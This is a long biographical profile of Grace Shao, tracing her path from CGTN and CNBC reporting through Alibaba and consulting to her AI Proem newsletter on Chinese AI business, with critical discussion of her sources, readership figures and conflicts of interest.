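# Grace Shao: from CNBC technology reporter to writer of the AI Proem newsletter

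## Education and reporting for CGTN and CNBC, to 2020

Grace Shao is an analyst in Hong Kong who writes AI Proem, an English-language newsletter on the business of artificial intelligence, mainly in China (a proem is a preface). She tells subscribers that she explains AI strategy "from both sides of the Pacific", and she writes for investors, researchers, policymakers and entrepreneurs. She is also a regular guest on programmes about Chinese AI, and the podcast NüVoices (2025) introduced her as a tech and AI analyst and researcher. Until 2020 she was a reporter, first for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN and then for the American business channel CNBC. She then worked in corporate communications before starting the newsletter.

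AI Proem runs on Substack, a platform where writers email newsletters to subscribers and can charge for some or all of them. Many Substack writers have both paying and free subscribers, including a novelist profiled in Yurieff's *The Writer Who Serialized Her Novels on Substack*, who had been sending out chapters since 2021. CNBC is an American business-news channel with a website and an office in Singapore. CGTN, the China Global Television Network, is the foreign-language arm of China's state broadcaster. In *Michael Wang*, a profile of a CGTN anchor, the World Economic Forum calls it the international network of China Media Group, the state company that runs China's national television and radio.

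Reporters on Chinese technology in those years wrote mostly about a handful of companies. Alibaba runs online marketplaces and rents out computing power to other businesses. Tencent owns WeChat, which people in China use to chat, pay bills, read blogs and watch videos. Shao said on Analyse Asia's *The Truth About China's Generative AI Revolution Nobody Talks About* that it had 1.2 billion users. ByteDance owns the short-video app Douyin and its counterpart abroad, TikTok. Huawei was the world's largest supplier of telecoms equipment and the second-biggest seller of smartphones, according to Feng and Hu's *From 5G to TikTok, 2019 was a tumultuous year for tech*.

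### From finance to journalism

Shao is a native of Beijing who grew up mostly in Canada. Her family moved to Vancouver when she was two. She returned to Beijing at 11, spent about three years in Chinese public schools, and went back to Canada at 15 for high school and university. This account and much of the detail about her early career come from *More Than China Watcher* (2025), for which Biyi, a middle-school classmate from Beijing, interviewed her for the China publication Elephant Room. They therefore rely on Shao's own memory, about five years after she left journalism.

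According to SoGal's short biography, *Grace Shao*, Shao has a bachelor of commerce in finance from the University of Alberta, a master's in communications from Tsinghua University in Beijing and a master's in journalism from Columbia University in New York. The biography gives no dates, but she seems to have been at Tsinghua around 2014. In *Grace Shao's 6 key tips to launch a successful media career*, Tauseef covered a lecture she gave there in September 2024 and wrote that she had sat in the same classroom a decade earlier. She went to Columbia later, after her first reporting jobs. On 1 April 2019, when Roush announced her move to CNBC in *CNBC hires Shao as Singapore reporter* (2019), she was still a student in New York.

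Shao had first studied at Tsinghua in 2012, before the master's, on a semester's exchange from her university in Canada. She had been learning German and planned to go to Berlin, but switched at the last minute to see "what the hype was about in China". She found that her Mandarin was worse than that of the other exchange students, who came from places like the Netherlands, Australia and Britain. She told Biyi that this hit her hard, because until then she had insisted that she was simply Canadian. After graduating she wanted to go back to Asia.

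She first tried finance, spending six months at a hedge fund. She told Biyi that she dressed up for the office every day but wanted to go out and meet people. She told Bernard Leong, the host of Analyse Asia, more bluntly that she had realised she was not good with numbers while analysing technology, media and telecoms companies as an intern. She said to Leong that she does not usually advertise her finance background, but in the same answer she listed analysing companies "from an investment perspective" among the things she brings to AI Proem. She may have been referring to the hedge fund, where she spent only those six months.

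Television appealed to Shao partly because of the Asian women who anchored on Bloomberg, the financial-news channel. She told Biyi that when she was growing up in Canada, they were practically the only Asian women on screen who came across as both clever and beautiful. Elsewhere, an Asian woman was "a nerd, a villain, or a sexual lure". Shao had been on television as a child in Beijing and later on local stations in Canada, and she was at ease in front of a camera. Business broadcasting let her use her finance degree and satisfy what she called her "need for attention". She did not think she was pretty enough to be an actress or clever enough to do well as a trader, but she thought a financial journalist could be a bit of both.

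Some of Shao's classmates at Columbia wanted to expose injustice and hold powerful people to account. Shao agreed that someone should, but told Biyi that she had gone into journalism to report business stories and interview interesting and important people. Her later move to working for companies looks less abrupt given that motive, because explaining businesses is closer to company work than investigating them is.

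At Tsinghua she joined Global Business Journalism, a graduate programme that trains reporters in economics and finance. Eric Fish, a graduate of the programme who had become an author and policy analyst, was one of the visiting speakers. Shao kept in touch with him, and Tauseef reports that he helped her publish her first professional story. "He taught me how to pitch editors because I didn't know how," she told the students in 2024.

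### CGTN, Shanghai and Beijing

Shao joined CGTN as an intern and moved into a full-time job there after graduation. Tauseef writes that she covered economics and trade in Shanghai. Roush called her a reporter and "sub anchor" in Beijing, presumably meaning that she filled in for the regular presenters. According to SoGal, she worked in both cities and covered business, trade and technology across Greater China, which includes Hong Kong and Taiwan.

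None of them gives her start or end date. She told Biyi that she left traditional journalism after about five years. Counting back from 2020 and subtracting her time at CNBC and Columbia leaves perhaps three or four years. Those years must also include a job that Roush mentions, as a technology reporter in China for S&P Global Market Intelligence, which sells financial data and research.

Her work for CGTN can be dated more firmly from one report. Global Business Journalism, in its list *Journalism work by alumni*, credits her with a piece titled "China responds to $100 million in tariffs imposed by Trump". The figure should almost certainly be $100 billion. In early April 2018 President Trump threatened tariffs on an additional $100 billion of Chinese imports, and a spokesman for China's commerce ministry replied that China did not want a trade war but was not afraid to fight one, as SteelOrbis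 reported in *MOC* (2018). If her piece covered that exchange, Shao was working for CGTN in the spring of 2018, and the tariffs in her title had been threatened but not yet imposed. By the end of May, China's foreign ministry was objecting to an American plan to go ahead with tariffs on $50 billion of goods despite a recent truce, according to Fortune's *China Strikes Back at Trump's 'Flip-Flop' on Tariffs* (2018).

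Shao told Leong that CGTN sent her across China, to rural areas and to third- and fourth-tier cities, the smaller and poorer ones that foreign visitors seldom see, and that this travel made her stay in the region. She also described CGTN to Leong as the biggest broadcaster in China, which fits the parent group better than its foreign-language channel.

She reported in English, but most of her colleagues and many of the people she interviewed were Chinese. Her spoken Chinese was patchy at first and her written Chinese was worse. She told Biyi that she often took interview notes in pinyin, which spells Chinese sounds in Latin letters, because she could not write the characters, and that she sometimes had not fully understood what she had heard. She therefore learned much of the bilingual skill she now uses in her work while at CGTN.

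As a Canadian citizen, she could join CGTN only as a "foreign expert", the official label for skilled foreigners working in China. Colleagues told her she need not come to internal meetings for Chinese employees, but they also counted her as Chinese when the meetings were for foreigners and told her to skip those too. She found this funny and "pretty bittersweet". Few others around her had returned from overseas, and she felt that CGTN did not quite know how to define her.

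She had taken the job at CGTN as a stepping stone to somewhere like Bloomberg or CNN, having seen others make that move and heard from people around her that this was how it worked. She told Biyi that she had not understood "the complexity and subtlety of a place like CGTN", but did not elaborate. Governments fund foreign-language channels largely to present their side to people abroad, and the Chinese government was a party to the tariff dispute, so it would be useful to know what CGTN's editors asked of a young Canadian covering trade. Her recollections are about belonging and her prospects, and include almost nothing about how CGTN chose, cut or approved stories, so they don't show how much freedom she had.

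Shao's first full-time reporting job was with CGTN, a state broadcaster, and much of it involved covering economics and trade. She talks openly about the job in interviews, but AI Proem's introductory page does not mention it. There she writes that she began by covering technology in Asia "for various international media", and the outlets she names include CNBC, Fortune and the Financial Times.

### CNBC, Singapore

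By the spring of 2019 Shao was finishing at Columbia, where she also hosted events in a speakers' series run by the Society of Professional Journalists, according to *Speaking & Teaching*, a page of her personal website. CNBC hired her as a digital reporter for its Singapore office, to start in June. She had gone into journalism to be on television, but according to Roush's notice, she would first write for the website, with digital videos to follow "down the line".

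SoGal describes Shao's CNBC beat as technology, trade and geopolitics throughout the Asia-Pacific region. Shao told Leong that she covered business and technology across the region, with a focus on China. Global Business Journalism lists five of her CNBC pieces: an explainer on the trade dispute between Japan and South Korea, two stories on deepfakes, one on Hong Kong's slide into recession, and one arguing that Canada might take a harder line on China whoever won its next election. Canada voted in October 2019, so she wrote the last piece in her first months in the job. CNBC also published her story on social media as a battleground in the Hong Kong protests on 15 August 2019.

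Few other individual stories are accessible, and half a dozen headlines are a small sample of a year's output. Still, they differ somewhat from what her later reputation would suggest. Most are about trade, elections and protest, and none mentions Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance or Huawei. The two stories on deepfakes, fake videos or recordings of real people made with AI software, are the closest to her present subject. One was about whether such videos would be a problem in the 2020 elections. She was therefore writing about a harmful use of AI about five years before she started a newsletter on the AI business.

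Descriptions of Shao's experience have tended to expand over time. When she spoke at Tsinghua in March 2025, Guery, in *AI and the quiet rise of China as a global innovator* (2025), called her a former "tech beat reporter" at both CNBC and CGTN who had spent a decade covering AI, business and geopolitics in China. She spent about half of the decade from 2015 in journalism and much of the rest working for companies or advising them. Her work at CGTN was at least as much about trade as about technology, and the job Roush described as technology reporting in 2019 was at S&P. Her work had certainly involved Chinese business for ten years, but it is an overstatement to say she covered AI for that long.

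The trade war between the United States and China was in its second year when Shao arrived in Singapore to cover the region, and it had spread from tariffs to technology. In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on the Entity List, a blacklist of firms that need a licence to buy American technology. It cited national security concerns, which Huawei disputes. Google then cut off the company's phones from Android updates and from apps such as Gmail. Feng and Hu counted more than a hundred Chinese additions to the list that year. They included two AI companies, SenseTime and Megvii, which the US government accused of taking part in the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Canada was also involved, because police in Vancouver had arrested Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, at the US government's request in late 2018. The United States and China signed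 a partial trade agreement in January 2020, but Huawei stayed on the list.

Shao has since complained to Leong that, from 2018 on, high-level geopolitical narratives "hijacked" many stories that were really about businesses and inventions. She had reported on the trade war's first months for a Chinese state channel and on its second year for an American one. Very few reporters have probably done both, which gives her complaint some weight. But a blacklist that restricts which chips and software a company may buy is a business story as well as a geopolitical one, and no technology reporter in 2019 could have left it out.

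After about a year at CNBC, she left both the network and journalism in 2020. She says she left because newsrooms in both China and the West had become too political for her. She told Biyi that she kept calling herself a journalist for years afterward.

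## Alibaba, consulting and the start of AI Proem, 2020 to 2024

One of Shao's reasons for leaving journalism was that newsrooms had become politicised, and another was personal. She told Biyi she was never a political person. Her time at CNBC coincided with social upheaval in the United States and across Asia, and she remembers newsrooms becoming polarised too. She eventually decided that "it wasn't my fight". She gave no example of an editor at either broadcaster changing or dropping a story, so it is hard to tell whether politics affected her own work or only the mood around her.

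The personal reason was that she was tired of having to be either Chinese or foreign, particularly in Beijing. Hong Kong suited her better because many people there come from a mixture of cultures.

Shao gave a more ordinary explanation to the writer Jasmine Sun in *China vs. Silicon Valley*, the first episode of Shao's own podcast. She said she saw people in the business losing their jobs every day, and the interesting beats were giving way to clickbait that made money. Sun remembered 2020 in much the same way. She had wanted to be a technology journalist but went to work for Substack instead. Shao's explanations are compatible, since a shrinking industry full of political arguments had less room for the business stories Shao wanted to report.

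### Alibaba in its difficult years

Alibaba was her next employer, or possibly the one after that. She told Leong on Analyse Asia that she worked in its strategic communications department, handling corporate PR and crisis management "during the most tumultuous years". She had previously dealt with press offices as a reporter. At CNBC, she once waited so long for a quote from the press office of Meitu, which makes photo-editing apps, that she panicked and imagined the company releasing all her unfiltered photos. She told that story in Cartwright and Rhodes's *BATTLE OF THE SYSTEMS*, a podcast episode from around the turn of 2025.

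In October 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech at a conference in Shanghai. Shao wrote in her November 2024 AI Proem post *Alibaba, the company behind Qwen* that the speech led to a series of high-profile government probes into the business. The share price, which had peaked at over $300, fell to $57 in October 2022, its lowest ever. In late 2023 Eddie Wu replaced Daniel Zhang as chief executive, and co-founder Joe Tsai returned to prominence as chairman.

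Other Chinese internet companies were also in trouble. Shao told Leong about anti-monopoly investigations, worries over data security and the delisting of the ride-hailing company Didi. Shares in US-listed Chinese companies fell, and foreign investors grew nervous. The companies cut staff, capped salaries and struggled to keep good people. She said this difficult period lasted from 2022 to 2024, though by her account the worst of the fall in Alibaba's shares was over by the end of 2022.

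The companies responded by going "back into their shells", Shao said, because it was "better to not stick your head out". Crisis communications at the time presumably involved saying very little. She hasn't described any particular crisis she worked on, or what she told reporters about it. She worked for one of the campaign's targets, and her recollections of it are mostly about the damage to business and morale. They hardly mention the regulators' case that large platforms had too much power over merchants and rivals and held too much personal data.

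She told Sun that she went to Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city, during the pandemic for a two-week work trip, plus two weeks of quarantine, and ended up staying for eight or nine months. She said the company's offices there were so spread out that the drive from one campus to her next meeting could take an hour and a half, through what felt like barren land.

### Which came first, Alibaba or consulting?

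Shao also advised technology companies as a consultant, though accounts differ on whether she did so before or after Alibaba. She told Leong that she joined a consultancy after Alibaba and that her clients there included the American payments company PayPal and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. TIME gave the same order, calling her "a former Alibaba manager turned IT consultant" in an article she quotes on the *In the News* page of her website. According to Biyi, however, she went straight from CNBC into "strategic advisory for tech and PE" (private equity).

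Shao's own summaries don't make clear whether she was an Alibaba employee or a consultant. On AI Proem's introductory page, she writes that she "worked for or consulted for" Alibaba, PayPal, Lenovo and the short-video company Kuaishou. In AI6P's *AISW #058*, a written interview for another newsletter, she lists Alibaba and its payments affiliate, Ant Financial, among the clients she has advised. She may have worked for Alibaba in both ways at different times.

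None of these accounts dates the Alibaba job. Biyi mentions Shao's departure from Alibaba as part of a difficult period that Shao places in 2022 and 2023. Shao also told Leong that she was mostly in Hong Kong during the pandemic and once went three years without visiting the mainland. If her long stay in Hangzhou came before that gap, she was probably visiting Alibaba's offices in 2020 or early 2021, not long after she left CNBC.

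Shao therefore most likely joined Alibaba soon after leaving CNBC, stayed until 2022 or 2023, then worked at the consultancy before starting her own firm. But she could have done some advisory work before Alibaba and made the Hangzhou trip as a consultant, so Biyi's version may be right too.

She has said even less about her consulting work than about her time at Alibaba. She told Cartwright and Rhodes that she had helped big technology firms with their international PR strategies. By July 2024 she was running Proem, her own communications consultancy.

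### From journalist to analyst

Working with and inside large technology companies made Shao realise how little she had known as a reporter about how businesses are run. She told Biyi that the experience brings more nuance to her coverage, but didn't say which of her old assumptions had turned out to be wrong.

Her comments on corporate image are probably the best evidence for the claim. She explained to Cartwright and Rhodes what her friend Ivy Yang calls "China shedding", in which Chinese companies play down their origins. Some register in Singapore and call themselves Singaporean. Others say they are international while their managers stay in China, or set up a new brand and pretend it is unrelated to the parent company. Shao called this essentially a PR strategy, and said that some firms had even removed their Chinese background from Wikipedia and got media outlets to change how they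 described the company. Someone who has worked in corporate communications is more likely than a reporter to question where such a description came from.

Shao now calls herself an analyst. She told Sun that a journalist's job is mostly to tell people what is happening, and that the world needs people who do that. In AI Proem, she wants to say what she thinks the facts mean. News reporters usually leave opinions to the people they quote, but she told Biyi that she no longer hides the "I think" behind other people's comments. She finds this "exhilaratingly liberating".

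The change was gradual. A few months after starting the newsletter, she told Cartwright and Rhodes that independent writing was a return to her roots as a technology reporter. In December 2025 she told Biyi that she wrote "as a business analyst, not a journalist".

She also came to believe, especially after leaving mainstream media, that true objectivity does not exist. Facts can be true, she told Biyi, but people interpret them through their upbringing, their reading and the company they keep. So when she started on Substack, she told readers about her background to help them understand why she sees things as she does. She gave Sun a more practical reason, that newsletter readers want personality, and she has been pushing herself to put more of her own life into her writing.

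This is a good argument for analysts to disclose their employers and clients as well as their upbringing. Employers and clients can influence an analyst as much as a childhood in two countries can, and readers are much less likely to guess who they are.

Working independently also meant that she no longer had an editor. In her interview with AI6P, she said that the editors at her reporting jobs had pointed out what her pieces were missing, checked facts and corrected her grammar, though their own biases sometimes influenced the coverage. She now occasionally asks a chatbot for similar help. She said she gets less pushback on her judgment this way, and she likes knowing that the editorial decisions are hers alone. She added that it is always good to have your biases checked.

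### Starting AI Proem

Shao returned to public writing in 2024, partly through opinion pieces for Fortune. In July the magazine published *A trip to Shanghai's AI mega-conference* (2024), her first-person account of an industry event that left her "disenchanted". In October it published her second commentary, *The U.S. leads on chips, but China has an underrated advantage* (2024), about data centres and electricity. Fortune introduced her both times as the founder of the consultancy Proem and did not mention a newsletter.

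By October, though, she had one. She told Biyi that she began writing on Substack in the second half of 2024. In her post that November, she described AI Proem as two to three months into "active writing", which points to a start in August or September. She told Leong in mid-2025 that she had just reached her one-year mark, so she may have started slightly earlier. Reletter's *AI Proem*, a newsletter directory entry from late 2026, puts the start three years earlier, in about 2023. What she wrote at the time is better evidence, since the directory may have rounded up or counted from the day she opened the account.

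She gave Cartwright and Rhodes three reasons for starting the newsletter. She was fascinated by AI and how it might change society, politics and the economy, and had quit a corporate job to write about it full time. (She didn't name the job, but if she left Alibaba in 2022 or 2023, it was more likely the consultancy.) She wanted to combine reporting with what she had learned about business, because she thought geopolitics was overshadowing a lot of innovation. She had also watched many talented reporters leave Hong Kong and mainland China, and felt somebody should still be telling the stories there.

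The gap she hoped to fill was as much in skills as in geography. Many people who understand the technology can't explain it well in writing, she told Biyi, and many good communicators lack an analytical or business mind. She offers an understanding of how companies in China operate, and doesn't claim technical expertise. Many of the people who contact her are investors outside China who need someone to interpret the country for them. At first she wrote about what interested her and the people around her, who, she told Leong, were mostly academics and investors.

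Shao had wanted to call the newsletter Preface, but a popular coffee shop in Hong Kong already used that name, as did a company she found on Google, which she thinks was an IT consulting firm. She looked up similar words and found "proem". She told AI6P that she worried at first because so few people know the word, but grew to like it because it is "a bit geeky and nerdy" and people ask her about it. The name also suited her aim of starting with the basics and going deeper along with her readers, since she was still learning about AI herself. She also uses it for her consultancy because she thinks companies hoping to avoid a crisis should know the basics too.

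The early newsletter was less focused on China than its later reputation suggests. Shao told Cartwright and Rhodes that it covered the construction of AI infrastructure worldwide, with a particular interest in Chinese technology companies. She had recently written about data centres in Canada, Malaysia and Thailand. In other early posts, she asked whether Huawei was "like China's Nvidia plus Google", looked at bitcoin mining and AI data centres, and listed popular AI apps that many users don't realise are Chinese. She said her October commentary for Fortune had attracted a lot of interest and that she had been building on it since.

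The newsletter grew slowly at first. In the November post on AI Proem, she wrote that she had started "without a single imported contact" and that the work was sometimes lonely and discouraging. Then Michael Spencer, who runs the newsletter AI Supremacy, published a guest article by her, which gave her the confidence to keep going. Around the same time, she passed 100 subscribers.

In the guest article, she went through Alibaba's AI models, cloud business, chips and investments, and concluded that the company was one of the most important players in Chinese AI, "if not, THE MOST IMPORTANT". She drew mainly on public material, such as Joe Tsai's remarks at a JP Morgan event and on a podcast, and quoted a former Huawei executive who praised Alibaba's models. She also included what seems to be hearsay, that Tsai had "apparently" got employees chanting that the share price would reach $200 again.

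She does not support the company or Chinese AI uncritically. In July she had told Fortune's readers that she agreed with Tsai's admission that China was at least two years behind the United States in generative AI. But the text of the Alibaba article does not mention that she used to work in the company's communications department. She may have said so in the short video that introduced it. By the standard she later described to Biyi, the article should have disclosed it too.

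## How AI Proem works: posts, podcast, readers and income

The Alibaba article was an early example of what Shao calls a deep dive, a long analysis of one company or market. Deep dives are still the core of AI Proem. As of August 2026, Shao writes on the newsletter's introductory page that she tries to post at least once a week, usually pairing a deep dive with a "more news-y" story, or an analysis with a podcast episode. She likens the newsletter to a cross between Stratechery, Ben Thompson's newsletter on the strategy of technology companies, and Sourcery, which interviews founders and investors.

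### Two long posts about Kling

Kling is a program that makes short videos from a written description or a still image. It belongs to Kuaishou, whose short-video app is the second most popular in China, after ByteDance's Douyin. Shao wrote a long post about Kling in April 2025 and another in November, and she approached Kuaishou differently in each.

Shao wrote the April AI Proem post, *The Ghibli Hype*, when OpenAI had just released a new image generator and people were filling social media with pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. She wanted to know how companies could make money from creative tools like these when relatively few people need them for work.

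Her answer came mostly from the China head of another company in the field, whom she doesn't name. He told her that an ordinary internet service costs the same to run for one user or a hundred, while an AI service costs a hundred times as much for a hundred users. The computers have to generate each video from scratch, so a company can't sign up users first and hope to earn money from them later. It needs customers who will pay from the start, such as advertising agencies, designers and architects, and they will pay for whatever lowers their costs. In Shao's example, a drop from $1.90 to $1.50 for a ten-second video is enough to make them switch tools.

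Shao cited a report by the investment bank Jefferies that Kling had more than 15,000 developers and business clients, who had made over 40 million videos with it. She also cited a forecast by the data company Statista that advertisers in China would spend about $252 billion in 2025, and argued that even a small percentage of the digital part of that market would make a good business. She concluded that Kling could be a turning point for Kuaishou. For readers who had never heard of the company, she added an appendix on its history, including Zynn, an app it launched in the United States in 2020 and withdrew a year later.

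The argument about costs is simplified, since ordinary internet services also cost more as they grow, but it explains why Kling targeted professionals. The market estimate is weaker. Most advertising money pays for placement, such as on Douyin or a search page, and Shao notes that AI video companies don't handle placement. Kling sells help making the advertisement, and she gives no figure for what advertisers spend on that. Her main source also worked for a company with the same business model, so he had reason to believe in it.

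AI Proem's *Kuaishou’s Strategy*, which Shao published the day after Thanksgiving, is looser and more personal. It opens with a deadly fire in Hong Kong that week, and she also admits to bingeing a teenage romance series. The post grew out of a conversation intended as a routine catch-up with a representative of Kling, who said film people's questions had surprised the team. Directors, actors and editors worried less about picture quality than about infringing copyright or devaluing skills they had spent their lives learning.

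The representative also described an event at a film school. When a well-known director explained how he plans actors' movements around the available space, a student asked why anyone working with AI should accept physical limits. The student added that directors would have to give up some control, because the model would interpret their instructions in its own way. This made Shao wonder whether people who grow up with AI will change how films are made, while most discussion is about speeding up current work. She thought the first big use might be mini-dramas, short melodramatic series for phones, because viewers won't zoom in to check whether an actor's fingers match the piano music. She wasn't sure how much she would like the results.

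According to material Kling gave Shao, the company was earning at a rate of more than $100 million a year by March 2025. Its revenue rose from about 150 million yuan in the first quarter to over 250 million in the second. About 70 percent came from professional creators and marketers, which supports the April argument that these groups will pay. But Shao doesn't quote any customers directly, and the revenue figures end five months before the post.

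Shao also treats rivals unevenly. The representative told her that only ByteDance's Seedance was doing something similar. Shao added the start-up MiniMax, whose strategy two unnamed investors had described to her as inconsistent. She left out Alibaba's video model, Wan, although in April she had put it in the same market.

### Research and AI tools

Shao told AI6P around mid-2025 that AI tools had made her research much more efficient. She thought Perplexity, an AI search engine, was the best for research, and she often checked facts with ChatGPT. She used Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for Chinese-language material and help with translations. She also used OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report, and occasionally DeepSeek. She may well have changed tools since then.

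She didn't fully trust the sources chatbots cited, so she usually opened the originals and also did conventional desk research. This is a better safeguard than asking a second chatbot, which may have learned the same mistake from the same web page.

She tries not to let AI write for her. She takes editing suggestions from chatbots but doesn't rely on them for full drafts. Outside work she mostly uses ordinary search engines because of the energy chatbot queries use. She uses AI software to transcribe her podcast and labels the transcripts "for reference only".

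The most distinctive material in both Kling posts came from conversations, so Shao couldn't have found it with a search tool, and it is harder for readers to check. She told AI6P that, as a trained journalist, she believes in crediting or linking to anything that isn't first-hand. In the April post she names Jefferies and Statista, but attributes ByteDance's advertising revenue only to "industry estimates". She also repeats a rumour, which she identifies as one, that Kling was less strict than other companies about which videos it used for training.

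### The podcast

Until June 2026, Shao's podcast was called *Differentiated Understanding*. In the first episode, Shao and Jasmine Sun compared technology cultures in China and the United States. By May 2026 the podcast had 27 episodes, including one with the American AI researcher Nathan Lambert about China's AI labs. For the second season, Shao planned to interview early-stage investors, founders, researchers and product managers.

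Shao briefly announced the podcast's new name, the *AI Proem Podcast*, in the notes to an episode from about 17 June. She didn't explain the change there, but the old name didn't indicate to listeners that there was a newsletter. Two weeks earlier, she had introduced an episode by telling them about AI Proem and spelling out "Proem".

The guest on 17 June was Tu Le, who runs the consultancy Sino Auto Insights and has worked in Detroit, Silicon Valley and Beijing. Shao warned listeners that she was "NOT A CAR person", because people had mocked her online the last time she discussed cars on the show. She asked Le to explain the Chinese electric-car industry from the beginning. He started with its size, saying that China buys almost as many passenger vehicles as Europe and the United States together. In 2025 BYD sold about 4.6 million vehicles, while Tesla sold 1.6 million.

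Other guests that season came from different lines of work. Tiezhen Wang used to work at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He told Shao that Chinese labs let anyone download their models because researchers keep public credit for their work, and the companies get attention and find it easier to recruit. Alex Lu, who advises European companies on AI, compared choosing an American model to hiring only people with doctorates, and choosing a Chinese one to hiring the most cost-efficient staff. TP Huang, an independent analyst who appeared by audio only, said that censorship had also protected China's internet companies from foreign competition while they grew.

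The guests know their subjects well and have varied jobs, but their opinions seem to vary less, and they often share Shao's view of how outsiders misunderstand China. Lu objected to describing AI as a competition between China and the United States because he thinks the two countries are developing it in different directions. Paul Triolo, who studies Chinese technology policy, told Shao why he was sceptical of the idea that one of the two countries will win a contest over AI. When Huang complained that English speakers get poor information about China, Shao replied that this was partly why she writes AI Proem.

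### Readers and press

In August 2026, Shao's introductory page listed "over ten thousand followers" for the newsletter, concentrated in technology, media and finance, particularly in the United States. It also listed an open rate (the share of emails that recipients open) of about 40 percent. Both figures are her own and appear in a paragraph addressed to possible sponsors.

Substack subscribers, paid or free, receive a writer's newsletter. Followers see the writer's short public notes in the app but don't necessarily receive the newsletter. The open rate applies to emails, so a 40 percent rate and ten thousand followers don't establish that 4,000 people read each post. Shao may be using "followers" loosely to mean subscribers, but she doesn't give a separate number for subscribers or for those who pay. By either count, her audience has grown a great deal since her first 100 subscribers.

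Shao says her followers include people at Tencent, Meta, Google, Nvidia and Alibaba, as well as start-ups, think tanks, universities, investment firms and newsrooms. A company could be on that list because one employee signed up. She described her followers more narrowly to AI6P, as "mostly investors and industry professionals". That fits better with her statement that much of her correspondence comes from investors outside China.

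Journalists also use her as a source. *In the News*, the page of press cuttings on her website, includes her comments to Fortune, TIME, the South China Morning Post, Rest of World and The Wire China on subjects including electric cars, Hangzhou's start-ups and the decline of SenseTime. The news agency AFP quoted one of her Substack posts, and the BBC had her as a guest on *The Artificial Human*. She has also appeared on Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* and on Big Technology Podcast, where the subjects included chip shortages and robotics.

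These appearances show that reporters and hosts find her useful, but being quoted in a news story is seldom a test of whether someone is right. The praise she reprints calls for similar caution because the people giving it, though they know the field, are also colleagues who appear on one another's shows. The China analyst Kyle Chan, who has been on her podcast, called her "one of the sharpest analysts of China's AI and tech sector out there", and the technology writer Azeem Azhar said much the same. Kevin Xu, another podcast guest, called her "wonderful", and Alex Kantrowitz, who had interviewed her on Big Technology Podcast, called her a "great guest".

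### Income and conflicts of interest

Shao sells her time as well as subscriptions. Paying subscribers can arrange one-on-one calls about Chinese technology, AI markets "or whatever's on your mind". Hedge funds and banks sometimes book more structured sessions, and she has spoken at the annual investment conferences of JP Morgan, UBS and Société Générale in Hong Kong and Singapore. She also offers lectures and commissioned research, and invites sponsors whose values match hers. She doesn't say how much any of this brings in, so the private work the newsletter attracts may earn her more than subscriptions do.

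Shao's consulting firm, Proem Communications, is a separate source of income. It advises AI and technology companies on how to present themselves internationally, provides media training, and helps clients prevent or handle crises. NüVoices' *Grace Shao, China’s AI boom and the myth of US-China race* (2025) adds two private-equity firms, KKR and Primavera, to the clients she had named elsewhere. It also describes her as "integral to" Alibaba's international corporate affairs team, which makes it more likely that she was an employee there. In August 2025 she was still consulting for technology companies while writing AI Proem. A year later she called herself an independent analyst and writer and described her work for companies in the past tense, so she may have cut back on consulting.

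Companies have therefore paid Shao to help shape how foreigners see them, and she also assesses those companies for foreign investors. The clearest case is Kuaishou, which she named as a client in the AI6P interview in about mid-2025. She had therefore advised it before the November post on Kling, and possibly before the April one. Neither post mentions this. Her introductory page names Kuaishou, so she isn't hiding the connection, but someone who receives a post by email would have to look for it.

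There is no evidence that Kuaishou or Alibaba paid for, approved or changed anything Shao wrote. Both Kling posts include details that a publicist would probably have left out. The April post mentions the rumour about training data, the failed American app and the company's state-backed shareholder. In November she wrote that the lack of an international standard for labelling AI videos scared her. But both posts end favourably, and she relied heavily on the company's account for the second. The Alibaba article has a similar weakness. In it she writes, without a source, that 80 percent of China's technology companies use Alibaba's cloud service, and she calls the scale "simply unmatchable". A writer with no ties to either company could have made the same choices, particularly one working alone from public material.

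While inviting sponsors, Shao says she keeps her editorial work "completely independent". She doesn't explain how she handles consulting clients, such as whether she avoids writing about a company while it is paying her. Brokers like Jefferies have to disclose certain business relationships with the companies they cover in research reports, but newsletter writers mostly decide for themselves what to disclose.

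Investors are a less obvious source of conflicts of interest. Hedge funds and private-equity firms are among both her clients and her sources, and they can gain or lose money on the companies she covers. The two investors criticised MiniMax while it was trying to raise money. Anyone deciding whether to buy a stake, and at what price, has an interest in how strong the company looks.

News outlets have also been inconsistent about her background. TIME mentioned her time at Alibaba. Fortune called her "an analyst of China's AI sector" and quoted her naming Kuaishou as a direct competitor to ByteDance in AI images and video, but the passage, as she reproduces it on her website, doesn't mention any work for Kuaishou. Shao may not have told the reporter about it, or may not have started advising the company yet.

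## What Shao has argued about Chinese AI, 2024 to 2026

Shao's views on Chinese AI changed considerably in her first year of writing about it. In July 2024 she thought Chinese developers were well behind American ones. By April 2025 she was arguing that American restrictions would make China's technology industry more self-sufficient. She set out both positions, and one in between, in opinion pieces for Fortune.

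### Three commentaries for Fortune

The first came out of the Shanghai conference that had disenchanted her. More than half the companies there were showing their own large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Shao noticed that most of the chatbots called for prompts in English, so she suspected that many were running on foreign models. When a visitor asked one image program for a cute baby boy with brown hair, it produced a baby with fuchsia skin and misaligned eyes.

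Shao attributed China's lag behind the United States in AI to limited access to data and chips. Models improve with more and better training data, and she thought Chinese developers were limited to data from inside the Great Firewall, China's system of internet censorship. American export controls also kept the most advanced processors out of the country. She expected two parallel AI ecosystems, one inside China and one outside, with the United States keeping its lead.

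Her suspicion about foreign models was reasonable. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many Chinese labs at first built on Meta's openly released models. The data argument was weaker, because the firewall blocks ordinary users from foreign websites but doesn't stop a company from collecting foreign text or starting with a model that someone else trained on it.

In October 2024 Shao turned from AI models to the data centres and electricity they need. American developers could wait up to four years for transformers and generators, and then had to deal with zoning rules and community hearings. The largest new data centres in Northern Virginia faced a wait of up to seven years for a grid connection. China had cheaper land and was adding over 200 gigawatts of renewable power a year, compared with 40 in the United States. The province of Guizhou had 23 key data centres running or under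 construction by 2022. Shao admitted that these advantages might not make up for China's weakness in chips, but wrote that China could catch up quickly if it learned to make powerful ones.

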